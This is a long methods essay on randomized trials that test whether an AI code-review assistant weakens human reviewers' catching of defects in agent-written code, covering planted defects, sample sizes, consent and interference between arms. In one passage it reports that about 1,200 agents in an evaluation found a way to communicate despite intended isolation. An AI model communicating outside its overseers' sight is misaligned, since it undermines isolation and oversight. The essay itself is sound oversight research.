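- **No help.** Reviewers see the diff and the results of the automatic tests.
- **Help on request.** Reviewers can click a button to read the assistant's comments.
- **Help always shown.** The comments appear beside the code from the start.

Running all the arms over the same weeks lets the company compare the displays directly, which Meta's separate trials did not allow. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar Sweden with both kinds of help. Developers generally preferred to have the AI's review upfront, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They could still miss more defects with the version they preferred.

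The no-help arm is the hardest to maintain, because engineers can paste code into a chatbot. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. One expected more cheating than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. The researchers suggested blocking AI tools, logging their use, and letting participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

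If reviewers in the no-help arm secretly use an AI tool, the two arms look more alike, which is especially harmful when the trial aims to show that the assistant does no damage. For example, if the assistant lowers the catch rate by 8 percentage points and half of the no-help reviewers use a similar tool with the same effect, the measured drop is only 4 points.

### Who takes part and what to randomize

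The company should enroll engineers who regularly review the agent's code, and exclude urgent fixes because a planted defect could delay the repair. Before assigning reviewers to arms, it should record how well each one knows the code and how skilled they are with AI. It can then randomize within groups of similar reviewers, so each arm gets a similar mix of newcomers and veterans.

A trial of oversight should randomize reviewers rather than individual diffs. The company fears that people will come to rely on the assistant by habit, and a reviewer who has its help on some diffs may review differently even on diffs where it is unavailable. Each reviewer should therefore stay in one arm for the whole trial, even though this requires a larger sample.

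### Planting defects without shipping them

The company could plant each defect as follows:

1. An experimenter copies a new agent-written diff and puts one serious defect in the copy. The original goes to a different reviewer as usual.
2. Two engineers outside the trial confirm that the defect is real and that the automatic tests miss it.
3. The experimenter runs the assistant on the copy once and stores its comments.
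4. The copy enters a reviewer's queue like any other diff. The server keeps a list of planted diffs and refuses to merge them, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Once the reviewer has submitted a verdict, the page reveals the defect and closes the diff.

The server has to enforce the block, because someone would eventually forget a manual rule. Only the assigned reviewer should be able to open the copy. Otherwise another engineer, or an AI agent searching the company's code for examples, could reuse the defective code in real work.

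Planted defects also have to resemble real ones. Tufano and colleagues based theirs on an existing classification of issues that reviewers find, and avoided bugs that crash the program because a developer would rarely submit such code. Only 22% of their planted issues in Java and 36% in Python were functional defects, and most of the others made the code harder to maintain. This mix is close to what reviewers normally report, but a trial of oversight should concentrate on defects that could do damage.

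The best defects to plant in new code are the kinds of mistake the agent has made before, which the company can collect from past agent-written diffs that caused an incident or that engineers later reversed. Defects that people invent may be too easy for the assistant to catch. If the assistant and the agent share an underlying model, the assistant may overlook exactly the mistakes that the agent tends to make, and invented defects would hide this weakness.

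If planted defects are too common, reviewers will start looking for them. Planted diffs also take up reviewers' time. If one in every 20 reviews is of a planted diff, about 5% of reviewing work goes into diffs that will never ship. That is a significant loss, since Meta withdrew its AI patches over a slowdown of about this size.

### What counts as a catch

A defect counts as caught if the reviewer describes the problem in a comment before accepting the diff. Two engineers should judge this independently, without knowing which arm the reviewer was in. The 33 guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the material and checking that the judges agree. The judges may still recognize the assistant's wording in some comments.

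The main outcome is the share of planted defects that reviewers catch. TimeSpent becomes a guardrail, and the company sets the largest increase it will accept, such as 10%. The company also measures the false alarm rate on diffs that engineers have checked thoroughly. It needs this rate to calculate $d'$, which measures reviewers' skill separately from their readiness to object.

The overall catch rate can rise even when reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose the assistant flags 70% of the planted defects, and reviewers without its help catch 60% of both the flagged and the unflagged defects. Reviewers who see its comments catch 95% of the flagged defects but only 40% of the others. Their overall catch rate is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%, well above 60%, even though they catch fewer of the defects that the assistant misses.

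The stored comments make this comparison possible because they show which defects the assistant flagged, even in the arm where nobody saw its comments. The company should report the catch rate for unflagged defects separately, because it is the most direct measure of whether people still check the AI's work.

### Employees' consent

Planting defects is more intrusive than changing a web page, because the company deceives its staff about some of their work and collects evidence of mistakes that could affect their careers. The 33 guidelines recommend informed consent that covers the AI and the logging of people's behaviour. If researchers deceive participants, an ethics board should approve the deception and the researchers should explain it afterwards. Maddila and colleagues mention neither consent nor ethics review for Meta's trials.

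Employees have taken part in formally reviewed AI trials before. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. The laboratory's review board approved the study, and each participant gave written consent. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal review even where the law does not require it.

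The company could ask reviewers in advance to consent to the whole procedure. It would tell them that some diffs over the next nine weeks will contain planted defects, but not which diffs. Reviewers could decline without their manager finding out. A separate team would hold the individual results, and managers would see only the totals for each arm. No human author would be harmed either, because the agent wrote all the planted diffs.

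This warning will probably make reviewers more careful in every arm. The comparison between arms remains fair, but the trial may understate the harm from the assistant, because reviewers who expect planted defects are less likely to rely on its comments. Testing employees secretly would be worse, though, and the secret would not last long after the first reviewer learned that a defect had been planted.

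### The margin and the sample size

The margin is the largest drop in the catch rate that the company would accept. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 agent-written diffs a week, 200 of which have a serious defect, and catch 60% of those defects, so they miss 80. A drop of 5 percentage points would raise that to 90. The people responsible for production should decide whether missing ten more of these defects a week is tolerable before they see any results.

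If $p_0$ is the catch rate without help, $p_1$ the catch rate with help and $M$ the margin, the number of planted defects needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{\bigl(M - (p_0 - p_1)\bigr)^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ depends on the risk of passing a harmful assistant and $z_\beta$ on the chance of passing a harmless one. For a one-sided error of 2.5%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. If the assistant has no effect, both catch rates are 60%, and with a margin of 5 points

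$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.24 + 0.24)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}505$$

The three arms together need about 4,515 planted defects. If one review in 20 contains a planted defect, the trial needs about 90,000 reviews, which would take 900 reviewers nine weeks at 11 agent-written diffs each per week. With this sample, the assistant passes if the observed catch rate with its help is no more than about 1.5 percentage points below the rate without it, because by chance alone the true gap could be 3.5 points larger than the observed one.

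The calculation treats every catch as independent. Each reviewer would see about five planted defects, and a careful reviewer is likely to catch several of them, so the real requirement is higher. The sample is also sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the plan | Planted defects per arm |
|---|---|
| None: 60% catch rate, 5-point margin | 1,505 |
| 10-point margin | 376 |
| 2-point margin | 9,408 |
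| The assistant lowers the catch rate by 2 points | about 4,200 |
| The assistant raises the catch rate by 2 points | about 760 |

If the assistant causes a small real drop in the catch rate, it therefore takes a larger trial to show reliably that the drop is within the margin. With a 2-point drop, which is within the margin, the assistant has only about a 39% chance of passing a trial with 1,505 defects per arm.

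A pilot should measure the catch rate first. If reviewers already catch 90% of defects, the formula gives a sample of only about 560 per arm, but a 5-point drop in the catch rate would then increase missed defects by half. Keeping that increase to 12.5%, as in the original plan, would require a margin of 1.25 points and a sample of about 9,000 per arm.

If the assistant flags 70% of defects, the separate comparison of unflagged defects has about 450 in each arm. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 9 points, so it would reveal a collapse in vigilance but could miss a smaller decline.

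### How strict should the threshold be?

The 33 guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies set precedents and false alarms would be harmful. A two-sided test at this threshold would raise the requirement for the company's trial to about 2,550 planted defects per arm. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 participants per group. The company's trial would not qualify, because it has only 300 reviewers per arm.

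The right threshold depends on how people will use the result. A company choosing whether to launch its own assistant can reasonably accept the usual 2.5% risk, since it can keep planting defects after launch and withdraw the assistant if the catch rate falls. Researchers who want to claim that AI help preserves human oversight in general should meet the stricter threshold, because other companies might rely on the claim without running their own trial.

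The company compares two kinds of help with no help, so it also has two chances to pass something harmful. It can keep the overall risk at 2.5% by fixing the order of the tests. It tests help on request first, and tests help that is always shown only if help on request passes. Dividing the error rate between the two tests would also work, but it requires about 1,820 defects per arm.

### Stopping early and fixing the analysis

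The company should stop the trial immediately if a planted defect reaches production. It should also drop either kind of help if an early check shows clear harm. It could check after 500 defects per arm and require a one-sided p-value below 0.001, which corresponds to a drop of about 10 points. If the early results look good, the company should still finish the trial, because the time guardrail and the unflagged defects need the full sample.

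The experimenters should publish a plan before the trial begins, with the main outcome, the margin, the statistical tests and the rules for excluding data. The main analysis should compare reviewers by the arm they were assigned to, even if those offered help on request never asked for it. A second analysis should leave out anyone who broke the rules, because cheating makes a harmful assistant look safer.

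Both AI models also need fixed versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this in its discussion of validity, though not in its 33 numbered guidelines. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants got access to a new model, Claude Opus 4, halfway through data collection. Only 11% used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. The company can avoid part of this problem by storing the assistant's comments on planted diffs before the trial starts.

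### What to publish, and how Meta's paper compares

Before the company knows the result, it should commit to publishing the number of reviewers and defects in each arm, the catch rates with confidence intervals, the guardrails, the model versions and every departure from the plan. It may have to keep the planted diffs private, because they contain its own code and future models could learn the answers. An outside auditor could inspect them instead.

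Maddila and colleagues published their account of Meta's trials before these guidelines existed. The table compares it with 13 of the 33.

| Guideline (number) | Meta's paper on AI patches |
|---|---|
| Random assignment with a defined control (25) | Met |
| Same measures in every group (18) | Met |
| Qualitative evidence on causes (17) | Met, through engineers' feedback |
| Harms reported in the main results (21) | Met for review time, but not for missed errors |
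| Exact p-values, and 0.005 for new claims (1) | Partly: in the results table, TimeSpent passes and TimeInReview (0.029) does not |
| Stopping rules with numerical thresholds (32) | Partly: Meta monitored its metrics but gives no thresholds |
| Confidence intervals (2) | Not met |
| Public registration of the plan (4) | None reported |
| Sample-size calculation (9) | None reported |
| Documented randomization (12) | Not met |
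| Shared data and code (22) | Not met |
| One main outcome chosen in advance (26) | Not met: there are three safety metrics |
| Ethics review and consent (28) | None reported |

Meta met the guidelines that matter most for finding a problem, and most of the gaps concern whether outsiders can check the work. Meta may have followed some of the other guidelines without reporting it. For example, it could have calculated a sample size but not published it. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines produces better research.

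### A randomized trial already used in AI safety

Researchers have already used large randomized trials to study dangers from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners learn laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers chose low-risk materials for the tasks.

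The precautions were much stricter than in Meta's trials. Hong and colleagues registered the trial publicly, obtained ethics approval and written consent, and gave everyone four hours of AI training before randomization. They blocked AI tools for the internet group on both the devices and the network. Even so, four of the 76 admitted to occasionally using AI for the study. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them across groups so the staff who tested them could not tell who had used AI.

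The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did (p = 0.759). In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

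The trial was too small because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They chose a one-sided error rate of 5% and 90% power. With those values, and the expected difference in place of the margin, the formula above gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned. With a success rate of 6.6%, they would have needed about 350 people per group to detect a doubling.

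The result provides limited reassurance. For the main outcome, the interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped. To show that it did not help much, they would have needed a larger sample and a margin defining the largest effect that would still count as small. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst case for later models.

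An oversight trial with experts would gather data much faster than the trial with beginners, because a reviewer can check a planted defect in minutes, while each beginner produced one main result after eight weeks. Reviewers also succeed often enough for a fall in their success rate to be measurable. But experts are scarce and expensive. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that they had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A company avoids this by testing its own staff during their normal work, but it can't easily confine them to a laboratory with restricted laptops. It also has to create its own answer key, whereas Hong and colleagues could check results by counting living cells and sequencing DNA.

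### Should such studies test hypotheses at all?

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should describe how people use AI rather than aim for statistical power. In their study, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, in about half of such trials.

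They reached their view while running volunteers through the procedure. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a single test to settle whether AI helps. They say researchers should instead record the mistakes people make at each step and how they interact with the AI. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. This error, which a p-value would not have revealed, suggested a possible safeguard in which AI systems refuse to give detailed instructions on laboratory equipment.

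This is a good argument for observing people closely, and the study by Hong and colleagues partly supports it. Their main test revealed little even with 153 participants, and the step-by-step records were more informative. An oversight trial should keep similar records of whether the reviewer opened the right file, commented on the faulty lines, understood the problem and blocked the diff.

Description alone can't establish whether AI caused a change. People differ, which is a reason to randomize and to recruit more participants, because with five in each group one unusually able person can reverse the result. Participants' own accounts can also mislead, as they did for the developers in METR's trial.

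Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the sample size without a power calculation. The group with AI should be about as large as 1 divided by the probability that a malicious user would give up on the AI after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group needs at least 100 people, so that researchers can observe successes that happen about 1% of the time. But the chance that someone gives up and the chance that AI enables a success are different quantities. Even if both are 1%, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no successes.

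They add that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies, but the company in the example does, because it has to decide whether to show the assistant to its reviewers. Meta faced the same kind of decision and used both a randomized comparison and its engineers' accounts.

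## What if one case affects another?

Random assignment does not protect a trial against interference, which occurs when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. In code review, a reviewer can carry habits from one diff to the next. Diffs from both arms can also wait for the same reviewer, so extra work in one arm delays the other. In both situations, the trial may measure an effect quite different from that of a full launch.

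### Reviewers who handle cases from both arms

Many trials of decision aids randomize cases, so the same person decides some cases with the aid and others without it. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that people's reliance on an aid can depend on how often they see it.

They model a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation in some cases. The judge has a default decision for every case and makes it whenever there is no recommendation. When a recommendation contradicts the default, the judge follows it with probability $J$. Raji and Liu consider three ways in which earlier cases could change $J$:

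- Exposure: $J$ rises with the share of past cases in which the judge saw a recommendation. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who gets advice only now and then may disregard it.
- Workload: $J$ falls as the share of past cases with a high-risk warning rises, because the judge can act on only so many warnings.
- Errors seen: $J$ falls as the judge sees more recommendations turn out wrong. This requires the judge to learn the outcomes before deciding later cases.

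The company's oversight trial would give that kind of feedback, because after each planted diff, reviewers with the assistant learn whether it missed the defect. They may then trust it less than they would in ordinary work, where many of its misses stay hidden. The company could avoid this by closing each diff with a neutral message and revealing the defects only after the trial.

Raji and Liu prove that SUTVA fails if $J$ changes with past assignments in a consistent direction and the judge would sometimes disagree with the algorithm. To see why, imagine two judges who think alike and face the same case with the same recommendation, but one has seen recommendations all week and the other hardly any. They follow the recommendation with different probabilities, so the same case with the same treatment can end in different decisions.

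The size of the error is easy to calculate for the exposure model. Suppose an AI assistant recommends blocking 30% of diffs, while reviewers on their own would block 10%. The difference, $\rho$, is 0.2. If reviewers always followed the assistant, the share of blocked diffs would rise by 20 percentage points. Since they follow it with probability $J$, the share rises by $\rho J$. Let $J = b + a \times (\text{share of past diffs with the assistant})$. Reviewers who have the assistant on half of their diffs then have $J = b + a/2$, and reviewers who have it on all of them have $J = b + a$. The two designs therefore measure

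$$\text{diffs randomized: } \rho\left(b + \frac{a}{2}\right), \qquad \text{reviewers randomized: } \rho(b + a), \qquad \text{gap: } \frac{a\rho}{2}$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $a = 0.4$, a trial that randomizes diffs measures an increase of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. After a full launch, the increase would be 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points.

In the workload model, the error goes the other way, and the trial overestimates the increase. Suppose reviewers start with $J = 0.5$, and $J$ falls by 0.4 times the share of past diffs on which they saw a warning. The assistant warns about 30% of the diffs it comments on. If it comments on half of the diffs, as in the trial, reviewers see warnings on 15% of them, $J$ is 0.44, and the trial finds an increase of 8.8 points. If it comments on all of them, $J$ is 0.38 and the increase is 7.6 points. An experimenter who doesn't know which habit is stronger therefore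 can't tell whether randomizing diffs gives an estimate that is too low or too high.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use. They also calculated how randomizing individual decisions biases estimates of accuracy. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time, and constant exposure would eventually make people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In a long trial with assistance on half of the decisions, agreement rises by only 10 points. Agreeing with the algorithm is right 90% of the time and disagreeing is right 10% of the time, so each missing point of agreement would have added 0.8 points of accuracy, and the trial understates the gain from the algorithm by 8 points.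 If people instead tire of the algorithm's mistakes and start to ignore it, the trial overstates the gain.

These calculations show what could go wrong, but there is little direct evidence on how strongly past exposure affects judges or code reviewers. Raji and Liu ran simulations with real bail decisions, but they programmed how the simulated judges relied on recommendations. Giving one judge all the recommendations and the other none, instead of splitting them evenly, changed the measured effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women and very little for white men. The tenfold change is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 154 cases involved non-white women and even a slight change can be a large multiple of a small effect.

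### A spillover test that found nothing

The bail decisions came from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a risk score and a recommendation on whether to demand cash bail. In odd-numbered cases, the judge received neither. The score and recommendation showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions in the first 1,891 cases.

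Imai and colleagues assumed that the cases did not affect each other. To support this assumption, they analysed only each person's first case in the study, so that nobody's earlier hearing could influence a later one. This is a good precaution against effects through the arrested person, but the same judge decided all the cases, so earlier decisions could still have influenced later ones.

Imai and colleagues' other defence was to test whether the judge's decisions depended on how many cases had come with a score on the previous date. The judge heard the cases on 274 dates, and they found no sign of such an effect (p = 0.71). But they also simulated the test's power and warned that it might detect only relatively large effects. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect if going from no scores to scores in every case on the previous date multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by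 2.7.

Raji and Liu object that a much larger sample would not have helped detect the interference they describe. In their model, the judge responds to the average exposure over all past cases. When half of the cases come with a score, that average soon settles near 50%, and after 100 cases it is usually within about 5 percentage points of that. In the code review example, a deviation of 5 points changes $J$ by 2 points and the chance of blocking a diff by 0.4 points. The test compares the real sequence of cases with reshuffled ones, but the average stays near 50% in all of them. To find out whether exposure matters, an experimenter would have to vary it, for example by giving some judges the score in 20% of cases and others in 80%.

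The test would still have caught a judge who reacted strongly to the previous day's scores, so it rules out one kind of spillover.

A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), gives the figures needed to estimate how large the remaining error could be. The judge demanded cash bail in 25.2% of the cases without a score, while the algorithm would have recommended it in 36.5%, so $\rho$ is about 0.11. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden and 24.5% when it was visible, so the judge followed it in roughly 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. In the exposure model, $b + a/2$ is therefore 0.19. Since $b$ cannot be negative, $a$ is at most about 0.37, and the gap $a\rho/2$ is at most about 2 percentage points.

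Under this model, showing the score in every case would have changed the cash bail rate by no more than about 2 points beyond what the trial could measure. That is small compared with a bail rate of 25%, but it could be as large as the effect the trial was measuring.

### Arms that share a queue

Interference can also happen when nobody's habits change. Suppose one reviewer can handle 10 diffs a day and 8 arrive. In a simple queueing model, diffs arrive at random times, reviews vary randomly in length, and the reviewer takes the diffs in order. If $\mu$ is the number the reviewer can handle per day and $\lambda$ the number that arrive, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

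$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{1}{10 - 8} = 0.5 \text{ days}$$

Now a company gives half the authors an AI agent, and they submit 20% more diffs. Arrivals rise to 8.8 a day and the average time to 0.83 days. All diffs wait in the same queue, so the average is 0.83 days in both arms and the trial shows no difference. When everyone has the agent, arrivals rise to 9.6 a day and the average time to 2.5 days.

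| Authors with the agent | Diffs per day | Average time | Difference between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 0.50 days | no trial |
| 25% | 8.4 | 0.63 days | none |
| 50% | 8.8 | 0.83 days | none |
| 75% | 9.2 | 1.25 days | none |
| 100% | 9.6 | 2.50 days | no trial |

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) uses two definitions that fit this problem. The total treatment effect is the outcome when everyone has the treatment minus the outcome when nobody has it, here 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 days. The spillover is the change in the control group caused by treating the others, here 0.83 − 0.5 = 0.33 days in a half-and-half trial. An ordinary A/B test compares the two arms with each other, so here it finds no difference and misses both effects.

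Unlike the reviewer in the model, a real reviewer with a growing queue may hurry or ask a colleague to take some diffs. Waiting times would then rise less than in the model, but a hurried reviewer may miss more defects in both arms.

The same model suggests a problem for trials like Meta's, where TimeInReview includes waiting. Suppose AI patches add 5% to the time spent reviewing a diff, and half of the diffs have them. The extra work delays all diffs, so those in both arms take about 0.57 days. Diffs with patches take less than 1% longer than the others. If all diffs had patches, the average would be 0.66 days, 31% longer than if none did.

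Meta's first trial of AI patches doesn't fit this pattern, because TimeInReview rose by 5.5%, nearly as much as TimeSpent. Reviewers may have put off the diffs with patches, or the two arms may have had largely separate reviewers. Maddila and colleagues don't publish enough detail to tell. If the arms shared reviewers, the slowdown after a full launch could have been larger than 5.5%.

Planted defects lengthen the queue too. If one review in 20 is of a planted diff, a reviewer with 8 real diffs a day has about 8.4 in total, and the average time rises by about a quarter. *Operational Dosage* (2024) examines a related problem in trials of services with a fixed number of staff. Adding participants gives each one less of the staff's time, which can shrink the measured effect and even lower the trial's statistical power. Similarly, an oversight trial that overloads its reviewers would no longer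 measure how they normally work.

### Congestion at Netflix, Meta and 718 firms

Spang and colleagues found this kind of interference at Netflix. During the COVID-19 pandemic, streaming services reduced the data rate of their videos to relieve the internet, and measurements showed that congestion fell. But when the researchers ran an A/B test on a very congested network, the reduced streams had 5% lower throughput and 5% higher delay than the control streams, as if reducing the data rate had made congestion worse. Both groups used the same network, so the control streams could use the capacity that the reduced streams had freed. The researchers confirmed this explanation by applying different treatments to two similar, reliably congested links.

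For software, the best evidence comes from comparisons between whole companies. Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms with records from January 2021 to March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, pull requests rose by 23% and lines of code by 30%. Completed work, measured by the tasks that firms marked as resolved, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

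Because Chen and Stratton compared firms, their estimates include the delays that agents cause for colleagues who share a reviewer. A trial that randomizes developers within one firm would miss those delays. Their study's weakness is that firms chose when to adopt agents. Chen and Stratton assume that early and late adopters would have changed in the same way without agents, and they argue that the timing depended largely on how long each firm's security and legal checks took. But a firm that expected a busy year might have hurried those checks, and some of the extra code and longer reviews would then have occurred without agents.

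Reviewers at Meta have faced a similar strain. Adams and colleagues report that in one year, the number of diffs per developer rose by 51% and the amount of code in each human-merged diff more than doubled. Some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review. In the queueing example, 51% more diffs would mean about 12 arrivals a day for a reviewer who can handle 10, and the queue would grow without limit.

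RADAR, Meta's automated reviewer, does some of this work in place of people. It has reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and has reached 25,000 a day. In the example with 9.6 arrivals a day, automating the review of one diff in six would bring the average time back down from 2.5 days to half a day.

Interference also complicates the evaluation of RADAR. Adams and colleagues report that the median review time was 35% shorter for diffs that went through RADAR than for those that people reviewed. But if RADAR shortens the reviewers' queue, the remaining human reviews also finish sooner, which the comparison leaves out. Their safety comparison has a separate problem because RADAR accepts only diffs that already look safe. Diffs that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other diffs, but this does not show how well RADAR reviews them.

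### AI agents that share information

Some trials use AI agents as the units, for example by giving one set of instructions to 100 copies of an agent and a different set to another 100. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had found a way to communicate, although they should have had no contact with one another. Experimenters therefore need to check that agents are isolated before counting each one as a separate observation.

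Agents may also affect each other without sending messages, for example by reading shared memory or code that another agent has changed. The oversight trial rules this out for planted diffs by using stored comments.

### Randomizing reviewers or whole teams

The most common remedy is cluster randomization, which assigns a whole group of cases to the same arm. If reviewers may carry habits from one diff to the next, the cluster should be all of one reviewer's diffs, and if reviewers share a queue, it should be the whole team's diffs.

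The price is a larger sample, because one reviewer's results tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike they are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than the results of different reviewers, and 1 if each reviewer catches either everything or nothing. With $m$ defects per reviewer, the required number of defects grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

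With an average catch rate of 60%, an ICC of 0.1 means that individual reviewers' catch rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 20 defects per reviewer, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. This raises the number of planted defects needed per arm from the 1,505 in the sample-size calculation to about 4,365, spread over some 218 reviewers.

| Defects per reviewer | Design effect | Defects per arm | Reviewers per arm |
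|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,505 | 1,505 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2,107 | about 421 |
| 20 | 2.9 | about 4,365 | about 218 |
| 50 | 5.9 | about 8,880 | about 178 |

Showing each reviewer more planted defects reduces the number of reviewers needed, but the trial always needs more than about 150 per arm (1,505 × 0.1).

The company's original plan of 300 reviewers per arm, with about five defects each, is too small if the ICC is 0.1. The company could recruit about 420 reviewers per arm, or keep the 300 and run the trial for about 16 weeks instead of nine, so that each reviewer sees about nine defects. A pilot should estimate the ICC as well as the catch rate.

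Randomizing teams increases the required sample size even more. If each team sees 100 planted defects and the ICC within teams is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and each arm needs about 90 teams. Few companies have that many teams reviewing the code of one AI agent. The design effect could be even larger for AI agents that communicate. If 100 agents all copy the same solution, the ICC is 1, the design effect is 100, and the agents count as a single observation.

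Clusters also help only if there is little contact between them. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes this problem at LinkedIn, where the people who view one person's posts also follow others. The company tried discarding every poster with more than 20% of their audience contact in the other arm. This removed about 85% of the posters, leaving 338,577 of 2.2 million, but overall contact across arms fell only from 30.0% to 28.7%. The discarded posters' viewers remained in the experiment, and many of them also interacted with the remaining posters in the other arm.

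LinkedIn then changed the method to remove the worst posters in small steps and reassign their viewers each time, which brought contact across arms below 10%. A company could use the same approach to group authors and reviewers who often work together. It would have far fewer people than LinkedIn, so it could remove far fewer of them.

### Varying the treated share

An experimenter can measure interference instead of trying to prevent it, by treating a larger share of some groups than of others. Economists have used this design to study help for job seekers, where one person may get a job that another would have got. Raji and Liu recommend it for decision aids, with each decision-maker's cases forming a group.

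In the exposure example, reviewers with the assistant on 25% of their diffs would show an effect of 8 percentage points, and those with it on 75% an effect of 12. A straight line through these points would predict 14 points at full exposure. The same method would fail badly in the queueing example, where giving agents to half of the authors adds 0.33 days. A straight line would predict an increase of 0.67 days when everyone has agents, but the true increase is 2 days. Some groups therefore need full exposure, and the experimenter has to decide whether that is safe. Spang and colleagues suggest using the stages of a gradual launch, since a company increases the treated share anyway. If outcomes in the control group shift as the share grows, there is probably interference, although something else may also have changed between stages.

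The drawback is that each comparison uses only some of the groups. Raji and Liu illustrate their argument with two identical judges, but real judges and reviewers differ, so an experimenter needs many of them at each level of exposure.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version that varies exposure over time. Some people always have the algorithm and some never do, while others gain or lose it at staggered dates. Researchers can then compare a person's first use of the algorithm with use after long practice. In simulations of growing reliance, this design estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomizing individual decisions did, but only when the trial had enough people. It needed about 175 people if constant exposure raised agreement with the algorithm by 20 percentage points, and about 3,700 if it raised agreement by 5. With fewer people, chance errors outweighed the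 benefit of removing the bias. A small company might therefore get a more accurate estimate by randomizing individual decisions, provided it knows roughly how large the bias could be.

### Alternating periods

A company with only a few teams can run a switchback experiment, which switches the treatment on and off for a whole team. Everyone in the queue then has the same treatment at any one time. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* as one of the most widely used designs for congested services, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. It works if the congestion from one period clears quickly in the next.

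A queue of code reviews may clear too slowly for a trial that switches the agent on and off. In the example, an average of 24 diffs are waiting or under review at 9.6 arrivals a day, compared with 4 at 8 arrivals a day. When the company switches the agent off, the reviewer can clear 2 more diffs a day than arrive, so the backlog takes about ten days to return to normal. It also builds up slowly. A standard formula for how long such a queue takes to settle, $1/(\sqrt{\mu} - \sqrt{\lambda})^2$, gives about 9 days at 8 arrivals a day and about 245 days at 9.6. If the company switched every week, the backlog would never build up fully, and part of it would carry over into the weeks without the agent. Both errors make the agent look less harmful than it is. Longer periods would reduce these errors, but fewer periods would fit in the trial.

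Alternating periods also don't solve the problem of habits that depend on long-run exposure, because reviewers who have the assistant every other month still have it only half the time. In Raji and Liu's exposure model, such a trial would show an effect of about 10 percentage points, the same as a trial that randomizes diffs, while a full launch would have an effect of 14 points.

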